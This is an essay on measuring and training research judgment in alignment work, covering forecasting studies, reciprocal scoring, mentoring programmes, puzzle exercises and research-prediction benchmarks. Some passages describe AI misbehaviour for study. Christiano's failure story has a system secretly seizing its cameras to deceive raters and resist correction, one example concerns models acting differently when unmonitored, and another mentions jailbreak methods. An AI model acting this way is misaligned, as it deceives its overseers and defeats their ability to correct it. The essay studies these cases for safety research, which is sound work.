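Waiting until 2100 won't show whose probability of extinction was more reasonable either, because there will be only one outcome. If humanity survives, a forecast of 1% will have a Brier score of 0.0002 and a forecast of 6% will score 0.0072, both of which are excellent. A better test will come in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions close and the institute can compare people's accuracy after two or three years with their accuracy after eight.

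People may answer long-term questions differently from short-term ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when nobody can soon prove them wrong. That is plausible, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would also have made ordinary forecasts for 2024.

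Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement points to a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Superforecasters would probably be more consistent, but they have mostly practiced on events much more likely than extinction.

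### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

In his earlier study of political experts, Philip Tetlock asked a few participants for much longer forecasts than the rest. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after a 25-year wait for the last ones to come due in 2022.

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether national borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. They left out countries like Iceland because including them would have made the task too easy.

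On nuclear weapons, specialists who had worked on the subject forecast more accurately than well-educated generalists, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better). India, Pakistan and North Korea all went on to test weapons and declare themselves nuclear powers. The specialists had put the 25-year chance for each country at 71% to 75%, while the generalists had put it at 51% to 54%. The specialists also gave lower chances than the generalists to Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, which did not build weapons, so they were not simply giving higher chances to every country.

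On borders, specialists had no advantage. They scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measured how well each group separated changes that happened from changes that didn't. The figures below are the chance that a forecast about a change that happened was higher than a forecast about one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

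| Subject and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Accuracy fell as people forecast further ahead, but the subject of the forecast mattered more. Even generalists found it easier to predict which countries would have nuclear weapons in 25 years than which borders would change in five. The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes this to nuclear proliferation having more regular causes. A country needs both the technology and a motive to build a bomb, while borders change for many different local reasons. He expects specialists to have the biggest advantage when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them.

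Tetlock and colleagues suggest testing whether a checklist of such causes could turn generalists into "instant experts" on nuclear weapons. If it could, people might improve their long-range forecasts by studying how a subject works, without first practising on hundreds of short-term questions.

The group that was more accurate at five years was also more accurate at 25, which is mild evidence that short-range accuracy carries over. But this was partly automatic, because Pakistan tested its nuclear weapons in 1998 and so the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from 1997 all came true at once. The result also depends on only three countries and 15 specialists, who spent about a minute on each country.

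Long-range forecasts also require a skill that people rarely need for short ones, which is working out how risk accumulates. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10% chance every five years compounds to about 41% over 25 years. Most people who gave a five-year chance of at least 10% raised it too little for the longer periods, although the nuclear specialists came closest to this calculation. Someone could practise on one-month questions for years and never discover this mistake.

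### A good record can hide a missed catastrophe

In 1997 the forecasters also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Within | Nuclear specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better record. But the two groups almost agree about the next period, so this record does not help anyone choose between their forecasts for 2047 or 2097. If someone had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists (0.85 against 0.73), even though the specialists' reasoning would have been the same.

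When a catastrophe is rare, the people who take it least seriously will usually have the best scores until it happens. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, with a penalty of −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 5% chance, another gives it 1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale are almost the same, at 0.90 and 0.98, but their logarithmic penalties are 3.0 and 4.6. The logarithmic score penalizes people more heavily for dismissing a disaster that then happens, but it can't show who is dismissing one that hasn't happened yet.

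### When a trend speeds up

Forecasters who start from similar past cases can be slow to notice when those cases have become a poor guide. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a math problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

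Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

He traces his errors to two habits. One was often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he did not know whether that would last. This compromise is sensible when unusual results tend to be followed by ordinary ones, but here the faster trend continued.

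Todd had also treated progress as a matter of adding points when it was closer to multiplying them. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who adds two points every six months will predict 10% after another 18 months, while someone who keeps doubling the score will predict 32%. The two forecasts are only two points apart after the first six months, so a forecaster who checked only short-term results could easily miss the mistake. (Doubling can't continue for long either, because no score can exceed 100%.)

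Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and other comparisons are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was slower than their own scenario had predicted, at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

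Always expecting acceleration would also be a mistake. The climate forecasts in the 2022 tournament were wrong because people expected too much progress. Short-term questions can help if forecasters use their misses to find out what they misunderstand about the world. Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. But a researcher can't tell which safety methods will still work on the improved systems just from knowing that AI is improving faster than expected.

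### Paying people to predict other forecasters

A forecaster who has to wait until 2050 for a prize has little reason to work hard today. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to pay people now. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two panels that can't communicate, and rewards each person for predicting the other panel's median forecast. Someone who expects the other panel to research the question carefully should do the same, because their own best estimate is then also their best guess of that panel's median.

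Suppose the panels estimate the chance that a current method for detecting deception will work on the leading AI models in ten years. Panel B's median is 30%. On panel A, Dana says 35% and Eli says 70%. Their reciprocal scores, where lower is better, are

Dana: (0.35 − 0.30)² = 0.0025

Eli: (0.70 − 0.30)² = 0.16

Dana wins the prize this week. If the method does work in ten years, Dana's Brier score on that forecast will be 0.845 and Eli's will be 0.18. That wouldn't prove that Eli had better judgment, since things with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But if Eli had seen a good reason for optimism that both panels missed, he would still have got a worse reciprocal score for giving his real opinion than for saying 30%.

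Reciprocal scoring is therefore another kind of expert key, and it can't detect a mistake that both panels share. Karger and colleagues think choosing forecasters with strong records makes shared mistakes less likely. But those records come from short-term questions, so the method depends on accuracy carrying over to long-term ones, which researchers haven't yet demonstrated.

They also suggest large panels, so that someone on the other side will probably have found any useful information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A specialised research field might struggle to fill a panel of that size. With five people, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so someone who knows the fact would usually do better to ignore it.

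People could also agree on a lazy answer. If everyone expects the others to say zero, nobody gains by doing the research. Karger and colleagues show that this problem disappears in a simple model if the prize is large enough, everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer, and everyone knows that at least one participant will always work hard. In practice, organisers would also have to keep the panels anonymous so that friends can't coordinate.

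Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One randomly assigned group could win $100 for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The table shows each group's median error relative to the lottery group's average, in standard deviations, so more negative numbers mean smaller errors.

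| How people could win | Median error | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | 41 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | 37 |

Rewarding people for matching superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding accuracy. On a second measure, which accounted for the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, rewarding accuracy did slightly better. The trial shows that rewarding people for matching a panel can make them try harder and forecast better when the panel is good at the task. All ten questions closed in less than four weeks, so the trial doesn't show that any panel is good at forecasting ten years ahead.

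The method can also score forecasts on questions whose answers will never be known. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. Nobody can observe the deaths under a policy the government did not adopt, just as nobody can observe the results of a rejected research project. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to use similar scores for judgments about which questions are most informative, a skill the IARPA tournament left out.

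The 2022 tournament included a version of this idea, and the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. They may have been better judges, but people often assume that others think as they do, which makes prediction easier for anyone with a typical opinion. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, so their low prediction scores may partly reflect their unusual view.

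## What training have alignment researchers tried?

Several alignment researchers have published the exercises they use to train research taste, in themselves or in people they mentor, though no method has yet been proven to work. Most of these exercises replace the missing research outcome with quicker feedback, such as a mentor's opinion, the results of someone else's paper or the answer to a puzzle.

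### Rating ideas and watching others try them

Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, suggests ways to get many more verdicts on ideas than finished projects provide, though less reliable ones.

In the first exercise, the researcher lists research ideas and a mentor rates each from 1 to 10. The researcher thinks about the ratings, then discusses any remaining disagreements with the mentor. It would make sense for the researcher to write down their own ratings first, for the same reason that a chess player commits to a move before uncovering the master's. A list of 20 ideas would then give 20 comparisons in an afternoon, while someone who chooses two projects a year would need ten years to make as many choices.

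A mentor's ratings are an expert key built from only one expert. In the study by Baig and colleagues, alignment researchers agreed about project proposals barely more often than chance, so a second mentor might rate the same list very differently. Some researchers who responded to Olah's list doubted that mentors help at all. Christian Szegedy said most of his research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and most of his best work began as ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since we hear much less from people who ignored their mentors and turned out to be wrong. He also suspected that many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start.

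In the second exercise, the researcher watches for other people testing ideas that the researcher has also had, and compares the results with what they expected. Olah says that someone who brainstorms seriously will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they test. This exercise provides real outcomes, including some for projects the researcher rejected. Einhorn and Hogarth's employer never gets that feedback about rejected applicants. The outcomes are still a biased sample, because other groups choose ideas that look good to them and often don't publish the failures. The researcher also needs to write down a prediction beforehand, or they may remember having expected whatever happened.

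Olah's other exercises don't produce a score. He suggests interviewing researchers about how they pick problems, reading the history of science to see why some people pursued directions their contemporaries ignored, and asking where one's research community might be wrong. He also recommends taking a week or two every couple of years to list the most promising directions as if starting from scratch, because people get attached to whatever they happened to work on first.

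Before committing more than a month to a project, Preetum Nakkiran writes a few pages on why the question is interesting, why the answer would be valuable and what he expects to find, and then gets feedback. He can later compare his expectations with the result.

Olah thinks exercises like these improved his own taste and helped the occasional person he mentored. He calls the list a rough note, and he didn't test it.

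### Predicting the answer before seeing it

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team mentioned earlier, gave more detailed advice in 2025. He compares a new researcher's intuition to an untrained neural network, which needs many examples, and suggests ways to get more examples and learn more from each.

One method is to predict a mentor's advice. Before asking whether to run experiment A or experiment B, the researcher predicts which one the mentor will choose and why. If the mentor chooses differently, the researcher tries to find out what the mentor knew or noticed that they didn't. Nanda strongly recommends repeating the mentor's reasoning back in one's own words and asking what is missing. This teaches the researcher the mentor's reasons as well as the decision, so they have a better chance of spotting a bad reason.

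Researchers can also use published papers as exercises by predicting each paper's methods, results and limitations before reading them. Suppose a paper tests whether models behave differently when they believe nobody is monitoring them. After reading the description of the experiment, the reader writes "65% that the difference is at least ten percentage points" and then checks the result. A reader who makes five predictions per paper and reads two papers a week will make about 500 predictions a year, and can calculate a Brier score for each one.

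Nanda warns that papers are a biased sample and often flawed. Someone could score well just by predicting that the new method will beat the old one. Like forecasting tournaments, the exercise also gives no practice in choosing which question to study.

Nanda advises researchers to record their predictions and keep a log for their own projects. After each phase, they should ask what surprised them and whether a failure came from bad luck, poor execution or poor judgment. A weekly review is one way to make time for this.

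Nanda also tells beginners to work first on skills with quick feedback, such as coding, running experiments and interpreting data. He expects that learning to choose projects will take longer and that people will rely on mentors in the meantime. He believes that getting better at one part of research taste often helps with the others, because they draw on the same knowledge of the field. That is more plausible than chess improving mathematics, since someone who has run 50 experiments on language models will know which proposed experiments are likely to fail. But nobody has tested how much that experience helps people judge which projects matter.

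The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has suggested "film study" for researchers. The name comes from sport, where players and coaches watch recordings of games to examine individual decisions. A researcher could record their screen during an afternoon of debugging, then review the recording with a colleague, pausing wherever they chose what to try next. They might see that they spent two hours rerunning an experiment when a five-minute check would have exposed the bug. This is close to a debrief, which has better evidence behind it than most methods in this field. Film study would probably help most with decisions that come up every week, because the researcher can soon try to do better.

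### Looking for a story in which the idea fails

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), developed a way to get feedback on theoretical ideas without running experiments. He proposes an algorithm for training an AI system, then looks for a plausible story in which the algorithm produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he changes the algorithm or looks for a new one.

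For example, an AI system might learn to predict what its cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses plans whose videos they would rate highly. In Christiano's failure story, the system understands the world better than the raters. It finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows people a wonderful but fake scene. One possible repair is to train AI assistants to point out consequences the raters missed. Christiano then looks for a story in which the repaired version fails.

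He also checks the stories by adding detail until it is clear whether they are consistent. One story required an AI system to simulate the world in full physical detail, including the computer running the simulation, which is impossible. He found that a more realistic version showed the same basic problem with the algorithm, so the algorithm still needed work.

A researcher can go through this cycle several times in a day. ARC describes that speed as the main benefit but acknowledges that the method may reject strategies that would work on real AI models. The researcher decides what counts as plausible, so someone with a mistaken picture of how AI systems learn could reject good algorithms for years without finding out. Working with a colleague who has a different picture might help.

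Christiano uses this for research and didn't present it as a training course. The method is also hard to copy from his description. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* observes that the published accounts give little guidance beyond "propose solutions" and "generate counterexamples", and tries to fill in the missing steps with worked examples.

### Physics puzzles at 95% confidence

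Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, has made the most ambitious attempt to train judgment directly. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), he argues that people can learn to think better about problems with poor feedback if they get good at inventing better feedback. He began with *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need little mathematics or background in physics.

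A typical puzzle of this kind has a boat floating in a swimming pool with a heavy rock on board. Someone throws the rock into the water and it sinks. Does the water level at the edge of the pool rise, fall or stay the same? (It falls. In the boat, the rock pushes aside its own weight in water, but on the bottom it pushes aside only its own volume, which weighs less.)

The solver takes as long as they need to become 95% confident before checking the answer. Next they review how they could have solved the puzzle better, which for Arnold includes how they could have reached the answer sooner. They grade themselves partly on whether they were right, but mainly on whether they learned something new about how to think. Then they pick another puzzle they expect to learn a lot from.

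With a 95% target, 20 puzzles are usually enough to reveal large overconfidence. A solver who is right 95% of the time has less than a 2% chance of making four or more mistakes in 20 puzzles. One who feels 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time has about an 89% chance.

Arnold's first attempt shows why the review matters. He tried several approaches, built models, made estimates and felt he was making progress, but got the wrong answer. His study partner, who relied more on thought experiments, got the right one.

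Arnold added two slower checks on top of this cycle. The first is whether the solver is getting better at the puzzles. The second is whether they seem to be getting better at their day job, and which other exercises would help with the problems they face there. At his trial workshops, he asked participants which skills they wished they had at work and whether they could design an exercise to train those skills. Arnold expected exercises closer to research to replace the physics puzzles, perhaps including small projects of about a week.

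The second check matters most, but it is also the weakest. People can count their correct answers to puzzles, but they have only an impression of whether they are better at their job, and after putting weeks into a training programme they will want that impression to be favourable.

Arnold proposed a stronger test. A large group would work in random order through difficult problems that each take between two hours and two days and come from several very different fields. As they worked, they would record whether they thought their current approach would succeed. If people who meet a problem late in the programme solve it more often than those who meet it early, the difference can't come from the problem being easier. A control group would skip most of the programme. This would be a good test of transfer between kinds of puzzle, though it would still use problems set by somebody else, with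 known answers.

When he described the programme, he had tried it for only a couple of weeks and said it was too early to tell whether it worked. About a year later, he wrote that he still couldn't point to any clearly helpful result.

### Nine confident predictions

Arnold also ran a planning exercise with *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. Players normally learn by moving things and seeing what happens. In the exercise, they write a complete plan for solving a level before making a move, and give each step a probability. If they don't know how part of the level works, they write down two or three guesses and plan for each. The goal is to solve the level on the first try.

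Writing down the probabilities is useful in itself, because plans are usually less likely to work than any of their steps. If a plan has five steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working, the whole plan has a 59% chance.

Arnold gave the exercise to three fairly young alignment researchers, one at a time. Each decided that a hard level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, gave that assumption about a 70% chance, and tried a plan that relied on it. When the plan failed, they did the same with a second assumption and then a third. One of them lowered an estimate to 60%, but all nine predictions were wrong.

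If each assumption had been 70% likely to hold, independently of the others, all nine would fail about once in 50,000 tries. They weren't independent, since each person made three predictions about the same level. But if we count only one prediction per person, the chance that all three would fail is still only 0.3³, or about 3%. So the researchers were probably overconfident, at least at this game.

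The designer of a level makes sure it has a solution, so if only one assumption leaves a way to solve it, that assumption must be true. Their reasoning would therefore have been defensible if they had ruled out every alternative, but they only thought they had. A researcher who reasons this way about a real project is in a worse position, because the problem may not be solvable.

A later group included more experienced people, several of them pessimistic about AI safety, and Arnold thought it did better overall. One person solved the level on the first try. Another failed but had given their plan a suitably low chance of working. A third made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance, and was surprised every time by how the plan went wrong. These were different people, so their results don't show that anyone learned to plan better. Arnold got good at a calibration quiz within a couple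 of hours, but found that the skill carried over poorly to predictions about things he cared about.

### Can people practise for a question nobody has asked?

Readers of Arnold's post raised two main objections. One reader argued that practice with quick feedback suits engineering, where people know what they are trying to build, but may harm a science in its early stages. When Darwin boarded the *Beagle*, he assumed, like nearly all naturalists, that species were permanent, so he couldn't have practised for discovering that they change. The reader thought researchers in a new science need to stay confused for years without forcing their confusion into a neat question. Alignment researchers still don't agree on what words like "agency" and "deception" mean, so a habit of looking for quick answers might lead them to settle on the wrong definitions.

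Arnold replied that he was proposing a way to train people, and that nobody should choose research questions by how quickly they give feedback. He thought researchers were already doing this, because experiments on current AI models make it easy for them to show that they are doing something real. He wanted exercises that would help people think about the vaguer problems. Without them, people could only follow their curiosity for months or years and hope they had good taste. He also agreed that physics puzzles were inadequate, and said he would probably give up if he didn't have much better exercises within six months.

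That answers the worry about research practice but leaves the Darwin problem open. Arnold thought designing suitable exercises would be fairly straightforward and would mainly take time. But none of the exercises he described requires people to come up with their own question.

The second objection was that toy puzzles may train people only for other toy puzzles. The reader who raised it had mostly seen people practise on simple video games or science problems with known answers, and he guessed that the skill didn't transfer beyond such tasks. He offered Michael Faraday as a counterexample to his own view, since Faraday got quick feedback from his experiments and was also very good at finding new questions.

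Another reader's experience fits the narrower kind of transfer, because she got better at the game she was practising. She spent about 12 hours on the puzzle game *Snakebird*, trying to plan her moves in advance and noticing when she felt overloaded. The six bonus levels seemed impossible at first, but she solved them all after completing 30 ordinary levels. Arnold suggested that she test what she was learning by writing general advice to her past self. She forgot solutions within minutes, so she could replay a level and check whether the advice helped, and sometimes it did.

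Arnold later replied that he didn't expect practice to improve thinking in general. Learning arithmetic doesn't make people better at everything, but they can use it wherever numbers come up, provided they notice that a problem involves numbers. He thinks considering more than one hypothesis, or noticing one's own confusion, works the same way. He had someone review the research on transfer, and concluded there were few good experiments on the kind of training he would expect to work. He asked sceptics whether they really believed that the best amount of such practice was none.

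Probably few people do, but they might prefer to practise on their own work. One commenter compared puzzles to lifting weights and said he would rather stay strong by doing things that require strength. That is sensible for debugging, where the work itself provides feedback, but it doesn't help much with choosing projects, where the problem is the lack of feedback. Another commenter thought Arnold had understated the effort, which he estimated at a year or two of full-time work. He could name only two people who had become impressive through this sort of practice.

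### What the mentoring programmes have measured

Many new alignment researchers learn through fellowships, where they work on a project under an experienced mentor for a few months. MATS, one of the largest, now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. It publishes more data than most, so it is a good place to look for evidence that such training works.

Much of the evidence is participants' own testimony. Scholars in the winter of 2023–24 told MATS that their research taste had improved by an average of 1.35 points out of 10. One former fellow said the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which is what Nanda's exercise of predicting a mentor's answers is meant to achieve. Others were less happy, and one said the programme had slowed their involvement in AI safety. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge publishes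 accounts from 12 fellows, who presumably aren't a random sample. The trials of medical simulations showed that people are poor judges of how much they have learned, though they may know whether a programme helped them find collaborators.

In a 2025 survey, MATS alumni cited better research or technical skill 32 times and a stronger CV 30 times as benefits of the programme. The first category combines judgment with skills like coding, so the survey can't show how much judgment improved.

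Placement records are more objective. MATS reports that 61% of the scholars who stayed for an extension that ended in spring 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and 75% had published results in some form. In an earlier survey of its first four programmes, MATS found that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. Only 46% of alumni responded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of the others were doing alignment research.

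These people might have found such work anyway. In the same survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but they had to guess. On a separate question, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests they were already very committed to the field.

MATS also asks mentors to rate fellows on technical skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. These ratings could in principle show who has good judgment. MATS (2026), a set of 31 unsigned analyses of the programme's data, examines how well these and other measures work. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the ratings. Mentors seem to let their overall impression of a fellow influence every rating. Judgment isn't one of the four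 categories, and if it were, it would be hard to separate from that impression.

Reviewers also grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. That comes closer to testing judgment, but MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds that the grades correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts) and hardly at all with the number of later publications (close to zero in all three). The grades may capture something that mentors' ratings and publication counts miss, or they may be mostly noise.

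For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS gave some applicants a research-taste test in which they evaluated an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares their results with whether any mentor's team included them on its ranked list of candidates.

| Test result | Applicants | Ranked by at least one team |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
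| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |

Another 24 applicants were caught misusing AI tools. If we pick one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one has the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless test. The teams apparently knew the scores, which may have influenced their rankings. The rankings also show only whether mentors wanted to work with someone. Applicants took the test once, before the programme, so it can't show whether MATS improved their taste.

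None of this is controlled evidence, and there seems to be no controlled evidence for any similar programme. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 such programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants, a matched group or a randomly assigned group. Only two had published the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

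Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who just got into a programme with people who just missed out. Programmes already have the application scores, and can often find out from public records where people work now. The two groups should be similar, because selectors can't judge applicants very precisely. One senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later, and the two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. If 50% of those who just missed out and 70% of those who just got in ended up in AI safety, a study would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so most programmes would have to pool their data.

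Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to a different suggestion, that the programme should, for one round, choose among its best applicants by lottery. He said that mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, and that the field can't risk weaker cohorts when very powerful AI may be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her design uses past decisions, so no mentor would have to take a different fellow. Someone who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, raised a harder problem, which is that such programmes may do most of their good through their top few participants, who were never close to being rejected. ML4Good has since published its own assessment and says it aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

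Thomas-Walters would measure whether people are working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. That would show whether a fellowship changes careers, but not whether it makes fellows better at choosing projects, since a fellow could get the job through a mentor's reference without having improved.

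## How could one tell that a researcher's judgment has improved?

A researcher's career is a poor guide to their judgment, so the judgment has to be tested directly. Researchers built most of the tests below for AI models, but also gave some to people.

| Measure | What it leaves out | How to score well without better judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting hidden results | Whether the experiment was worth running | Learn a rule of thumb, such as "the newer method wins" |
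| Reaching a good result with less computing | Whether the problem was worth solving | Tune the work to the data used for scoring |
| Forecasting one's own experiments | How much the answers would matter | Propose experiments with obvious results |
| Experts' ratings of research plans | Whether the plan works in practice | Promise an impressive study that nobody can afford |
| Later career success | The effects of luck, mentors and resources | Move to a fashionable topic |

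### Which of two ideas worked?

The simplest test is to describe two research ideas to the researcher and ask which one gave better results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built 1,585 such questions from conference papers. For example, a question might be which of two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules succeeds more often. Both results come from the same paper, which should make the comparison fair. The ideas are compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner is the one that did better on most of them. Reviewers checked samples of the answers in four rounds. In the first round they found mistakes in 11% of the sample, most often because software had misread whether a high or a low number was good. In the last round they found mistakes in 2.5%.

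Wen and colleagues then recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to answer 45 of the questions. These researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgment.

| Who answered | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| AI system built by Wen and colleagues | 29 | 64.4% |

The panels did no better than chance. The 60% score for the best person on each topic is weak evidence that some researchers have the skill, because Wen and colleagues chose those people by their scores on these same questions. Topics had an average of nine questions each, and if five people answered nine questions by flipping coins, the best of them would on average get about 69% right. A fair test would pick the best researchers on one set of questions and score them on another.

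With only 45 questions, the panels' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The AI system beat them by seven questions. It did better on the full set, where it got 77% right. It also got 63.6% right on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, but that sample is too small to rule out luck.

The AI system is also evidence that this kind of judgment can be learned. It was a version of the language model GPT-4.1 that could search earlier papers. Its accuracy was about 52% before Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 older pairs and higher afterwards, so the descriptions must contain cues that predict the results. Some of these cues may be superficial. The researchers tested 289 surface features, such as how specialised an idea sounded, and the system's accuracy averaged 81% when a feature favoured the winning idea and 69% when it didn't. A person could presumably learn some of the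 same cues, but working through 6,000 pairs at nine minutes each would take about 900 hours.

### Running the experiments to make the answer key

Test designers can avoid the biases of published papers by running the experiments themselves. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated small artificial datasets and asked which of three recipes for training a neural network would work best on each. They ran every recipe ten times and kept a question only if the best recipe's worst run beat every run of the other two. This makes the answers very reliable, but it also removes questions where the recipes perform similarly, much as the filters in Baig and colleagues' study of alignment proposals removed close cases.

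Ten machine learning researchers averaged 51% on 50 of these questions, and the best scored 66%. Guessing would give 33%, so the test detects some human skill. The leading AI models scored about 76% on the full set of 500.

People could improve their scores on this test without learning much about research. Ren and colleagues had an AI model collect general rules from practice questions, such as which optimiser makes faster progress in a short training run. Giving an older model, GPT-4o, a list of 20 of these rules raised its score on new questions from 53.2% to 67.6%. A trainee who memorised the list might gain as much. They would learn something real about small training runs, but it probably wouldn't help them choose a six-month project.

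The researchers also found a good way to detect reliance on rules of thumb, which was to offer the same three recipes with two datasets, chosen so that each had a different best recipe. Anyone who ignores the dataset can get at most half of these questions right, and four AI models scored between 46% and 50%. A test for alignment researchers could likewise describe one experiment that gave opposite results on two AI models.

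Predicting results has some practical value. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave an AI research agent a second model that predicted which of the agent's candidate solutions was most promising, so it didn't have to run them all. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could also run small pilot experiments.

### Getting further with the same computer

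Someone might be poor at predicting results and still do good research by choosing informative experiments and learning from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill. A person or an AI model plays the Researcher, who decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A fixed AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers without offering advice. Since everyone uses the same Coder, differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the score much.

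In an example task, the Researcher has about 5 billion tokens (fragments of words) of messy web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small language model. The Researcher might first ask for an equal share from each language, then see which languages the model handles badly and change the mix. Each attempt can use one processor for up to 40 hours.

The score is a compute multiplier:

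multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score / hours the model needed to reach the same score

Suppose an expert uses all 40 hours and finishes with a certain score, and a model first reaches that score after 20 hours. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Typical experts would presumably be further behind the model. But the model's advantage was mostly speed. Its final results were only about 14% better than the experts', measured from a deliberately weak starting solution.

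Processor time is a better measure than the number of experiments, because one "experiment" can contain several training runs. The best expert attempts averaged 49 proposed experiments and Opus 5.5's averaged 24, but this doesn't mean the model needed half as much experimentation. Another Claude model, Fable 5.1, often combined runs this way, and a person who wanted a good score could do the same.

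Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick, reliable feedback. Scoring usually took under ten minutes, so a Researcher could soon find out whether an idea had helped. On four tasks, they also tried withholding the scoring method, so the model had to work out how to measure progress. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts never tried this version, so the result can't show whether people cope better than the model without a clear score, which alignment researchers seldom have.

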